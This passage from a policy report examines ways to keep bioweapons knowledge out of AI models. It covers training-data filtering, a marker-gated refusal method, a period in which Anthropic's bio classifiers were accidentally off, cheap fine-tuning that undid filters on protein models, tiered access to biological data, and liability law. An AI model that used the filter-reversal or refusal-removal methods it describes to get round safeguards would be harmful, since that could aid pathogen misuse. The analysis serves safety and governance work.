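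The parameter-steering method in *Beyond Data Filtering* could produce both models from a single training run. For the public version, the developer would zero out the parameters that hold the hazardous knowledge. It is unclear whether that knowledge would stay separate in a very large model, where hazardous and harmless biology draw on many of the same ideas.

A team at the South Korean company NAVER tried the opposite approach in *Mark, Don't Erase*, published in July 2026. Their method, Token Inoculation, keeps the hazardous knowledge in the model and teaches it to answer only when a special marker is present. It has two training stages:

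1. The researchers took 5,000 papers from the collection that WMDP's creators had compiled. They scored each sentence by whether its wording was closer to laboratory manipulation or to clinical medicine, and put the marker in front of the 40.5% that scored highest for manipulation. They then continued pretraining an existing model on this text, mixed with ordinary articles.
2. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker placed just before the correct answer. For 500 of the same questions they also included a copy without the marker, paired with a refusal.

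In normal service the marker is absent, so the model refuses. The researchers compared the method with RMU, the unlearning method, and with refusal training that used the same refusals but none of the hazardous answers. These are the results for a model with 14 billion parameters:

| Method | WMDP biology | Biology, virology and non-science subjects from MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.2% | 79.7% |
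| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% |

Scores can fall below the 25% expected from guessing because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The 17.9% score therefore shows that the model is refusing to share knowledge that it retains by design.

Teaching the model the answers made its refusals more precise. To test why, the researchers varied the share of correct answers in the second stage from 30% to 100%. The more of the hazardous material a model still knew, the better it tended to be at refusing hazardous questions while answering related harmless ones (a correlation of 0.54). This resembles the finding that models trained with some toxic text are easier to steer away from toxicity. A developer that relies on refusals could make them less precise by filtering too much.

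The refusals are still far from precise. When the researchers asked ordinary virology questions without showing answer options, the model refused 30% of them. A model with only refusal training refused 48%, and either rate would irritate a working virologist.

The open-ended test also exposed a weakness in unlearning that multiple-choice tests miss. A wrong answer about a pathogen can still reveal which materials or conditions to try. On 142 questions whose correct answers contained usable detail, language models acting as judges found such detail in 38.7% of the RMU model's replies, most of which were wrong. The figure for Token Inoculation was 8.5%.

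A provider could serve a vetted scientist by having its software insert the marker at the start of the model's reply, where users cannot write. Users do not get the same effect by typing the marker into a question, which slightly raised the refusal rate in the researchers' test, from 86.3% to 88.8%. However, the marked answers in the main experiments were mostly single letters from multiple-choice questions, which do little to prepare a model to help with research.

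Token Inoculation offers no protection if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets the knowledge and can insert the marker. The paper limits its claims to closed-weight models for this reason. For an open-weight release, a developer would have to remove the knowledge or accept that anyone can get it.

### Eleven months without classifiers

All these arrangements depend on the developer identifying the right people and keeping its safeguards running. Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that it had failed at both for almost a year.

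Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and it first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with the models. About 50,000 people had access during that time and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with a model.

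The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have revealed the problem. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even the lower tier of attacker in its plans. It thought someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. That left only 62 among 133 million exchanges, though the review could find only what Sonnet 5 recognised as harmful.

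The episode weakens the case for relying on classifiers alone, which was Jerry Wei's preference for chemical and biological weapons. A misplaced flag cannot turn off pretraining filtering, so a filtered model would have lacked the hazardous knowledge for all eleven months. But Anthropic could repair the classifiers and search the old transcripts because it controlled the service.

It also shows how hard vetting is. A programme for vetted scientists would have to check its members far better than these vendors did, and keep checking them. The more useful the fuller model is, the more people will want access, and the more checking the programme will have to do.

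### Reasons not to filter

Developers compete on abilities that are closely related to the hazardous ones. In Moonshot AI's launch post, K3.1 Pro's main selling point was coding. It scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Moonshot would probably have lost that position if it had removed enough code to make the model bad at hacking. It instead removed what it could do without, roughly as one would expect of any business in its place.

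Pressure can also come from China. AsiaOne reports that, in the week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools that discover software flaws. A company that publishes its weights worldwide has an interest in showing that it has already dealt with the problem.

A developer's restraint also protects only against misuse of its own models. Attackers can use any open-weight model, so the danger depends mostly on the most capable one whose developer took no precautions. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was already slightly better at exploits than the filtered K3.1 Pro. Moonshot could reasonably conclude that filtering more heavily would have driven away customers and left attackers about as well equipped. If every developer reasons this way, none will filter much.

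A curator's filter avoids part of this problem, but commercial pressure also gives developers a reason to add the missing material back.

### Should developers have a duty to act?

A duty would change that reasoning, because a company that gave up some ability would know that its competitors had to do the same. Developers are also better placed than curators to meet a demanding standard. Few organisations can afford to train a model with trillions of parameters, and those that can are also able to afford a comparison version of its later training stages, as Moonshot did. Unlike most curators, developers earn money from the result.

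A further argument applies to open-weight models, where the developer makes the last decision that anyone can still reverse. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro less than two weeks before releasing its weights, and AISI published its results a month after the release. If those results had been alarming, nobody could have acted on them. A duty to give outside testers enough time before release would delay the developer by a few weeks without making the model less capable.

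A duty to filter is harder to defend. Moonshot would have satisfied a regulator that checked only for a filter, since it found the sources of the ability, removed them from two stages of training, and measured and published the effect. Yet its model could still match a leading closed model from five months earlier. For closed-weight models, the duty might even do harm, because it would rule out methods such as Token Inoculation that need the hazardous knowledge to make refusals precise.

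Regulators could instead limit what a finished model can do and leave the method to the developer. Such a limit would fit both kinds of release, because regulators could test an open-weight model without its refusals and a closed one with all its safeguards running. The right level would be hard to set. A strict limit on exploit writing might stop the release of any good open-weight coding model, and defenders who cannot send their code to an outside company would lose the most. A limit that moves with the best closed models, like the one Moonshot chose for itself, hardly restrains anyone.

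Penalties could also discourage developers from looking for problems. Much of the evidence in this dispute exists because companies volunteered it. Critics could compare Moonshot's released model with the 90.5% figure only because the company chose to publish it. Anthropic's account of its missing classifiers was similarly damaging to the company. If developers are fined for bad results but not for failing to measure, their lawyers will advise against measuring. A duty would therefore have to require developers to make the comparison, and penalise them more heavily for skipping or hiding it than for reporting a poor result.

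A smaller developer that fine-tunes someone else's model on its own documents may have no way to test the model for weapons knowledge and little reason to suspect it has any. It could meet a modest duty by starting from a filtered corpus or a tested model, if curators and larger developers provide them.

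## Is the answer different for biological sequence data?

The answer is partly different, because the people who run biological databases have more control over their data than anyone has over web text. Models of proteins and genomes learn mostly from a few public databases, which label sequences with the organism they came from. A developer can use those labels to leave out a group of viruses cleanly. But in a study by the UK's AISI, less than $80 of computing undid such a filter, because the missing sequences were still public. Database operators could make a filter last longer by withholding sequences, but only those they have not yet released.

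### What sequence models learn from

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and DNA as a string that uses only four different letters. Sequence models train on these strings much as language models train on text. Meta's ESM-2 models learn by predicting hidden amino acids. Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute and its partners, learns to predict the next letter of DNA. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe it in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, a 2025 preprint.

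Biological sequence data contains no written instructions or explanations. A model trained on it learns which mutations tend to survive in nature. Mutations that ruin a protein rarely do, so the model gives them a low probability, and researchers can use these probabilities to predict which human mutations cause disease. With enough viral data, a model might also predict which mutations help a virus spread or escape immunity.

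ESM-2's training data comes from UniRef, a public collection of protein sequences. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) lists the Genome Taxonomy Database, Ensembl and the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) among Evo 2's sources. Laboratories submit sequences to public archives such as NCBI's, whereas Common Crawl copies web pages that their owners did not submit. An archive could therefore set conditions for accepting and sharing data.

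The labels also make filtering much more accurate. AISI's researchers found the viral proteins by looking up each sequence's organism in NCBI's catalogue of species. When they marked which viruses were on official biosecurity lists, they had to add nine entries by hand and delete one false match. By comparison, fewer than half of the documents flagged by O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist were about the target subjects.

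### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out

Brixi and colleagues excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) but kept viruses that infect bacteria. Because they planned to release the model openly, they wanted to avoid spreading the ability to design viruses that cause human disease.

The exclusion seemed to work. Evo 2 was bad at predicting the genomes of eukaryotic viruses, and its predictions about mutations in human viruses did not correlate with laboratory results. When the team tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the output was effectively random. They warned that further training might undo the effect of the exclusion.

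The team also published its training data, OpenGenome2, which excludes the same viruses. It therefore acted as both developer and curator, and anyone who trains only on OpenGenome2 also trains without those viruses.

EvolutionaryScale, which makes protein models, took a similar approach with ESM3-open. According to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed viral data and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents. It also filtered harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

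Few other developers have done this. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* counts Evo among only a handful of biological design tools with any such safeguard. Some researchers need viral data. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained on viruses to study them, and judges the risk low partly because only 0.2% of those viruses infect humans.

### The AISI experiment

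Nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with the released one, so it is hard to say how much the exclusion took away. Researchers from AISI, Oxford and other institutions made that comparison for protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published in October 2026. They trained 23 models with the ESM-2 design, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Some learned from the full data, and the rest from data with one of these sets removed:

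| Proteins removed | Sequences | Share of the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| From virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| From all viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| From all viruses, plus similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

Each set contains the one above it. The team trained the largest model only on the full data and with the two widest filters.

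The researchers gave the models three tests. In the first, a model guesses a hidden amino acid. In the second, the researchers compare the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements from 31 experiments on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins. A correlation of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the third, the model predicts which distant parts of a protein's chain touch once it has folded.

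On the first test, filtering made models of every size worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins practically unchanged. The narrowest filter removed only about one sequence in 900, but in the 650-million-parameter model it did 63% as much damage as the widest. On the other two tests, removing all viral proteins had these effects:

| Model size | Correlation for viral mutations | Precision for contacts in viral proteins |
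| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 million | no significant change | −1.6 points |
| 650 million | −0.068 | −1.7 points |
| 3 billion | −0.124 | −2.8 points |

The losses grew with model size because the unfiltered models learned more about viruses as they got larger, while the filtered ones gained less from the added size. Between the smallest and the largest model, the filtered version improved 36% as much as the unfiltered one at ranking viral mutations, but 99% as much at ranking mutations in other proteins. Rathi and Radford had seen the same trend in language models.

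But about 78% of the largest model's loss on the guessing test came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Retroviruses were also the only family with a clear loss on the mutation test, where scores for the family that includes influenza hardly changed. ESM-2 models learn little about most viruses even without filtering, so a filter has little to remove. The study is therefore better evidence that filtering is selective than that filtering would keep a stronger model from learning about influenza.

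The researchers then tried to undo the filter by fine-tuning the models on the viral sequences they had removed. Full recovery was most expensive for the largest model on the guessing test, where it took between 14 and 24 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. At the upper end, on a processor that could in theory do 989 × 10¹² operations a second but achieves 34% of that, the cost is:

24 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.34 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 71,400 seconds ≈ 19.8 hours

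19.8 hours × $4 an hour ≈ $79

By the same calculation, recovery on the mutation test cost at most $23. The cost rose with model size, and the team thinks it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But $79 paid for only about 0.4% as much computation as pretraining the model took. If that share stays similar, undoing the filter will cost far less than the developer spent on pretraining.

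The cost is close to the $50 estimate for language models, but here the attacker doesn't have to search for documents, because the missing material is already in a public database, sorted by species.

The team ran each configuration only once and stopped training earlier than ESM-2's creators had. Their tests measure knowledge of viral proteins, and nobody has established how that relates to the ability to cause harm. Some newer protein models look up related sequences while they run, so filtering their training data may achieve less, as it does when a language model can search for documents.

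### Why the databases matter

A developer's filter stays effective only while the missing data is hard to obtain. If curators kept the viral sequences out of public databases, even an attacker with plenty of computing power could have nothing to train on. This is the strongest argument for placing a duty on curators, since a developer cannot control what other people download.

Data controls could also help developers. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) argues that openly releasing a model would be less worrying if the data needed to misuse it were controlled.

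The AISI results suggest that such controls could be fairly precise. When the team removed some virus families from the training data of the 650-million-parameter model, the model got worse at those families but lost little of its ability on other viruses. Training on the remaining viruses did not make up for the missing data.

However, a rule that covered only particular species would be too narrow. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that data on close relatives could largely make up for a virus missing from Evo 2's training data. More distant relatives helped much less. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, used fine-tuning to restore some of Evo 2's abilities, even for a virus that was not in the fine-tuning data. A specialised tool still did much better.

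Even a broad filtering rule would leave some capability recoverable. In the AISI study, fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap between the largest filtered model's score on viral mutations and the unfiltered model's original score. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead, so filtering out the viral data still made a difference.

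### Biosecurity Data Levels

After a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on biological data to prevent harmful uses of AI. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, an article in *Science*, then proposed a system of Biosecurity Data Levels. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, which shares several of its authors, sets out the five levels:

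| Level | Data covered | Access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Everything not listed below | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility and virulence, for families likely to infect humans | Approval for each use, in a secure computing environment |
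| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the known natural strains, for families that could cause human pandemics | Screening beforehand, in a secure computing environment |

The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, which introduces an interview with one of the proposal's authors, estimates that the restrictions would affect about 1% of biological data.

In a secure environment, scientists send their programs to the data instead of downloading it, and only checked results leave. OpenSAFELY gives researchers access to English health records this way. For the most hazardous data, the raw weights of any model trained in the environment would also stay inside, which would rule out an open-weight release. Nobody has yet shown that this works for very large training runs.

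The upper levels focus on functional data, which come from experiments that measure what a change in a virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that such effects are hard to predict from a genome alone because cells and bodies are complicated. They acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if such predictions worked broadly. AISI's protein models give a small reason for concern, because the largest unfiltered one learned something about mutations in retroviruses from sequences alone, which the proposal would put at level 0 or 1.

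Functional data is easier to control because there is less of it. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a National Academies report, notes that good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Producing more requires laboratory experiments, which take money and skill.

### Who would decide

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules specific enough that two laboratories with similar data reach the same answer. The lead scientist would assign data a level before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would check the choice by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

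These details are meant to fix problems with earlier rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of the research it oversees, so it is not a neutral judge. Its committees can take months to grant access to human genetic data, and scientists find their decisions hard to appeal. Many US biosafety rules apply only to institutions that receive government money, while the board's rules would cover companies too.

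Under this plan, databases would enforce the levels but not choose them. Their curators, unlike curators of web text, would not have to decide for themselves what is hazardous. The plan would also spare each developer the guessing that the makers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open had to do.

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would restrict the models instead of the data, with stricter checks on users of riskier tools. This could cover a model trained on viral data that is already public, but only if its developer does not release the weights. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports on a RAND study that recommends protecting both tools and datasets. The study's lead author, Steph Guerra, suggested large public projects to produce medical data, with tiered access to the datasets most open to misuse.

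Some proposals mainly aim to make data easier to use. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) presents managed access as a way to connect scattered, incompatible American datasets. *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, a US commission's recommendation, asks Congress to create a single point of entry for researchers. This aim is compatible with controlling access, since a single point of entry is also a convenient place to check who wants to use the data.

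### What is already public, and who needs it

The biggest objection is that most of the data is already out of curators' control. Wei and colleagues collected more than ten million distinct sequences from viruses found in humans, all from NCBI's public site. AISI's team trained its models in 2026 on a 2021 version of UniRef. Even if UniRef deleted every viral protein, older copies would be enough to repeat the attack.

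Bloomfield and colleagues accept this and would apply their levels only to new data. The proposal therefore can't repair the filters on Evo 2 or ESM3-open. It could keep future functional measurements from becoming public, and those may matter more as models improve. Other countries would need similar rules, because a laboratory there could otherwise publish the same measurements.

Restrictions also affect people who fight disease. Black and colleagues point out that weakening genome models' performance on viruses may slow vaccine design, particularly in a pandemic. *Pathogen genomic surveillance and the AI revolution* describes researchers who combined ESM-2 with public SARS-CoV-2 genomes to predict which changes would benefit the virus and which variants would evade immunity. A health agency wants those predictions so it can prepare, but an attacker could also want them to cause harm.

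*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher who admires Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal, considers how it would have worked in the first days of the outbreak. The proposal would lift data restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This would help once officials recognise an outbreak, but surveillance has to start earlier, and vaccine researchers need models already trained on related viruses. The exemption is also permanent in practice, since nobody can withdraw the data once it is public. Over time, the viruses that have caused the worst outbreaks would have the most public data.

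Closed datasets would also make oversight harder. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that outsiders can't easily judge what a model might do if they can't see its training data. A board could give independent testers access, but universities and small companies would lose some of their ability to check each other's work.

When the US government asked for advice on such risks, Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of protein-design scientists, said it expected no consensus among researchers on whether to restrict training data, limit access to models or do something else. Secure environments with enough processors for AI training are also expensive, and small laboratories would need public money to use them.

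### How far this applies to text

The case for control at source is weaker for text, because no organisation has the position that NCBI has for sequence data. Even if Common Crawl dropped a virology page, a lecture or a forum post might explain the same method in other words. Web pages also lack labels that identify hazardous knowledge, so a board could not write a rule for them as simple as one based on virus families.

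Some text is scarce enough to control in a similar way, but mainly before publication, while a laboratory or journal can still withhold the hazardous steps. Dataset curators usually get involved after publication, though they can restrict collections they assemble themselves, as with WMDP.

Bloomfield and colleagues note in *Science* that scientists are combining biological models with general-purpose reasoning models and AI agents. A language model trained without virology papers could still run a protein model trained on viral data, so a developer that filters training text also has to consider which biological tools its model can use.

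## Whom does the law hold responsible?

The law puts almost all the responsibility on model developers. As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the EU, the US or China requires dataset curators or developers to filter out hazardous knowledge. The strictest laws require the largest developers to assess the danger and reduce it, but let them choose the method. A non-binding Chinese framework recommends that developers keep weapons-related data out of training.

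Criminal law does little to assign responsibility, because most hazardous knowledge is legal to publish. LAION withdrew its dataset over images that were illegal to possess, but possessing a virology paper is usually legal.

### Model providers under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its duties on "providers". Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, even for free. Large language models are the usual example of general-purpose models. The scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever they are located.

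A curator who publishes only data is therefore not a provider. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, sorts the key actors into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and does not list curators. Ai2, for example, could be a provider because it publishes the Olmo models, but not because it publishes the Dolma dataset.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out what every provider of a general-purpose model owes:

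- technical documentation, including the training process and test results, for regulators who ask for it
- information for companies that build the model into their own products
- a policy for complying with copyright law
- a public summary of the content used for training

Providers of open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The article does not require filtering. The summary is the most relevant duty, but the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* says it is meant to provide transparency, so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights.

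Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The *Article 55* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines this as large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, including risk to public health and security. These providers must test their models adversarially, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks "including their sources" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). Training data could well be such a source, but the provider decides how to deal with it.

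The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about 318 times what O'Brien and colleagues used for each of their models. A small company that trains a model like theirs on an unfiltered corpus would normally have no duty under Article 55, and a curator's filter would help such developers most.

### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, with effect from 27 July according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The amendment did not change Articles 53 and 55. The list of amendments in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) skips from Article 50 to Article 56. The Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models was due to begin on 2 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

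The amendment also contains the EU's most direct reference to cleaning data for safety, in a ban on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers any system that foreseeably produces such material without significant technical modification, if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles) list data cleaning and refusal training among possible precautions.

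Lawmakers could write a similar rule for weapons knowledge. But even the existing rule lets providers choose their precautions, and a similar one would be less useful for open-weight models. A developer could argue that fine-tuning away a model's refusals is a significant technical modification, so the developer isn't responsible for it.

### Filtering in the Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 by following a code that independent experts drafted for the Commission. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as voluntary and lists Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories, but not Meta, Moonshot or DeepSeek. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the law's requirements in some other way.

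Measure 5.1 of the code, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to appropriate safety mitigations and gives eight examples. The first is filtering and cleaning training data, for example data that could make a model behave badly, such as records of reasoning that don't reflect how a model reached its answer. This example does not mention weapons. The others include refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and withholding a model's weights at first.

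The measure's general standard may matter more than its examples. It requires mitigations to be robust enough against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, given how the developer releases the model. That standard would be hard to meet with refusal training alone in an open-weight model, because users can train the refusals away. A developer might have to filter the training data, find something better or keep the weights closed.

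Signatories also promise not to proceed with a model until they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to give regulators a report describing each mitigation and its limitations. The chairs who led drafting of this chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

### Openly licensed datasets

The AI Act does impose one duty on suppliers, in Article 25(4), which concerns high-risk AI systems such as tools for screening job applicants and safety components of some machines. In the amended wording on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the provider of such a system and anyone supplying it with models, tools or components must agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs to comply, but the supplier doesn't have to remove anything.

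The duty does not apply to suppliers who publicly release components, other than general-purpose models, under a free and open-source licence. The European Commission's *Recital 103* includes data among such components, so an openly licensed corpus should qualify. But Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 103* reproduces a passage on components that are sold or otherwise monetised, which suggests that a company selling a dataset to the maker of a high-risk system would have to sign an agreement. The European Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages exempt suppliers to provide documentation such as data sheets.

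The exemption therefore makes only a limited difference here. Even without it, a curator would have to give information to the maker of a product such as a recruitment tool, but not to the developer of a general-purpose chatbot. The 2026 amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Can a dataset be a defective product?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for deaths, injuries and some damage to property, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It is separate from the AI Act, which does not compensate victims. The new rules cover products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. A model released in November 2026, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, stays under the 1985 rules, which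 left it uncertain whether software counted as a product.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product. Its recitals include AI systems in that category and treat their providers as manufacturers.

Victims can also claim from the maker of a defective component. A training dataset might count as a component, because the definition includes intangible items that a manufacturer integrates into a product. The recitals give an example that involves data, the live traffic feed in a navigation system.

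The case against treating a training corpus as a product or part of one looks stronger. The directive's recitals exclude information, including the content of digital files such as e-books. Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) concludes that data which isn't software is not a product, apart from files that control manufacturing equipment. A navigation system also needs its traffic feed for as long as it runs, whereas a trained model works as before if the developer deletes the corpus, so a court may doubt that the corpus is part of the model.

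A lawyer for the victims could reply that the traffic feed counts as a component even though it, too, is a service rather than a product. No court has decided the question.

A nonprofit curator has another defence. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion doesn't fit exactly, since a dataset isn't software. But the curator may not need it, because manufacturers are not liable for things they never placed on the market, and only a commercial supplier can place something on the market. Under the recitals, if a company builds non-commercial open-source software into its product, victims can claim from the company but not from the software's developers. A court would probably treat a free dataset the same way. A curator that sells its corpus, or gives it away to attract customers for a paid service, could lose this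 protection.

Developers of open-weight models can't assume that they are exempt, because a company can place a product on the market without charging for it. Uploading weights to a public repository doesn't in itself count as placing them on the market, but it does when it is part of a commercial activity. A company that releases weights to promote its paid service seems to fit that description, though nobody has tested this in court.

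### American state laws

The US state laws on frontier models all bind developers, and only the biggest ones bear the full duties.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. They choose the measures themselves but must follow the framework they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Pretraining data filtering is voluntary, but it becomes enforceable once a developer includes it in its framework, which may discourage developers from including it.

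SB 53 also excludes risks from information a model provides if the public can already get it in a similar form elsewhere. The statute is therefore a weaker reason to filter web text, because nearly all of that text was public when a crawler collected it.

Another Californian law, AB 2013, applies much more widely. It requires the developer of almost any generative AI system offered to Californians to post a summary of its training data, including whether the developer cleaned or modified the datasets and for what purpose. A developer that removed virology papers would have to mention the cleaning in general terms, but the law does not require developers to remove anything. Because the law covers cleaning by the developer, the summary may reveal little about what a curator removed earlier.

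New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

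Neither law requires developers to filter out hazardous knowledge, and neither covers an organisation that only publishes datasets. Even if the laws did cover such organisations, the $500 million threshold would exclude nearly all curators.

### China's standards on training data

China regulates training data more directly. Its rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, require companies that offer the technology to the public to use lawfully obtained training data and to improve its quality. The rules do not cover organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to a curator who only publishes a corpus.

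A Chinese national standard on the security of pretraining and fine-tuning data, GB/T 45652-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is written for providers of generative AI services. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which has no legal force by itself, although companies have good reason to follow what regulators recommend. Chinese standards of this kind focus on illegal and "harmful" content, such as incitement, pornography and discrimination. Under a 2024 document from the committee behind the standard, for example, providers should reject any source in which such content exceeds 5%, a test that a virology journal would easily pass.

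The committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024, does advise developers to select training data strictly and exclude sensitive data on high-risk fields such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This is the closest any of these governments has come to asking for the filter that O'Brien and colleagues built. But the framework has no penalties and doesn't define "sensitive", so a developer could comply by removing a few weapons manuals and keeping every dual-use paper.

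### A hypothetical case

Suppose a German nonprofit publishes a free, openly licensed web corpus that includes detailed virology methods. A Californian company with $800 million in annual revenue trains a model on it, using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The company doesn't filter the corpus and relies on refusal training instead. In February 2027 it gives away the weights worldwide and sells access to a hosted version. A man in France downloads the weights, removes the refusals with a little fine-tuning, and uses the model to help him make a pathogen that kills 60 people.

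| Rules | What the nonprofit owes | What the company owes | Untested in court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Nothing | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary, risk assessment and mitigation | Whether refusal training is adequate mitigation for open weights |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Probably nothing | Compensation, if the model was defective | Nearly everything |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing | A framework it follows, and an incident report within 15 days | How far the exception for public information reaches |
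| California's AB 2013 | Nothing | A summary of its training data | How much detail about cleaning is enough |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing | A framework, and an incident report within 72 hours | The whole law, which is not yet in force |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Nothing | Duties similar to California's, and audits from 2028 | The whole law, which is not yet in force |
| China's rules | Nothing | Nothing, unless it offers a service to the public there | Whether giving away weights counts as such a service |

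The company trained the model with 20 times the computing power at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so it gets no exemption for releasing the model openly. If it failed to mitigate the risk, the Commission could fine it up to $24 million (3% of its worldwide turnover), none of which would go to the victims' families.

The families would rely on the Product Liability Directive, and the company could contest almost every step of their claim. It might first argue that the model only supplied information. In *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, MLex expects AI companies to cite the Krone judgment, in which the EU's highest court refused to treat a newspaper's faulty health advice as a defective product. MLex adds that Krone was a much simpler case. A newspaper prints the same advice for everyone, while a model can answer follow-up questions and correct a user's mistakes.

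The families would then have to prove that the model was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. Courts consider foreseeable use, which can include misuse. But the recitals describe foreseeable use as lawful and readily predictable, and their examples are lapses of concentration and children's behaviour. The company would argue that making a pathogen is a crime and that a product does not have to be safe when someone uses it to commit murder.

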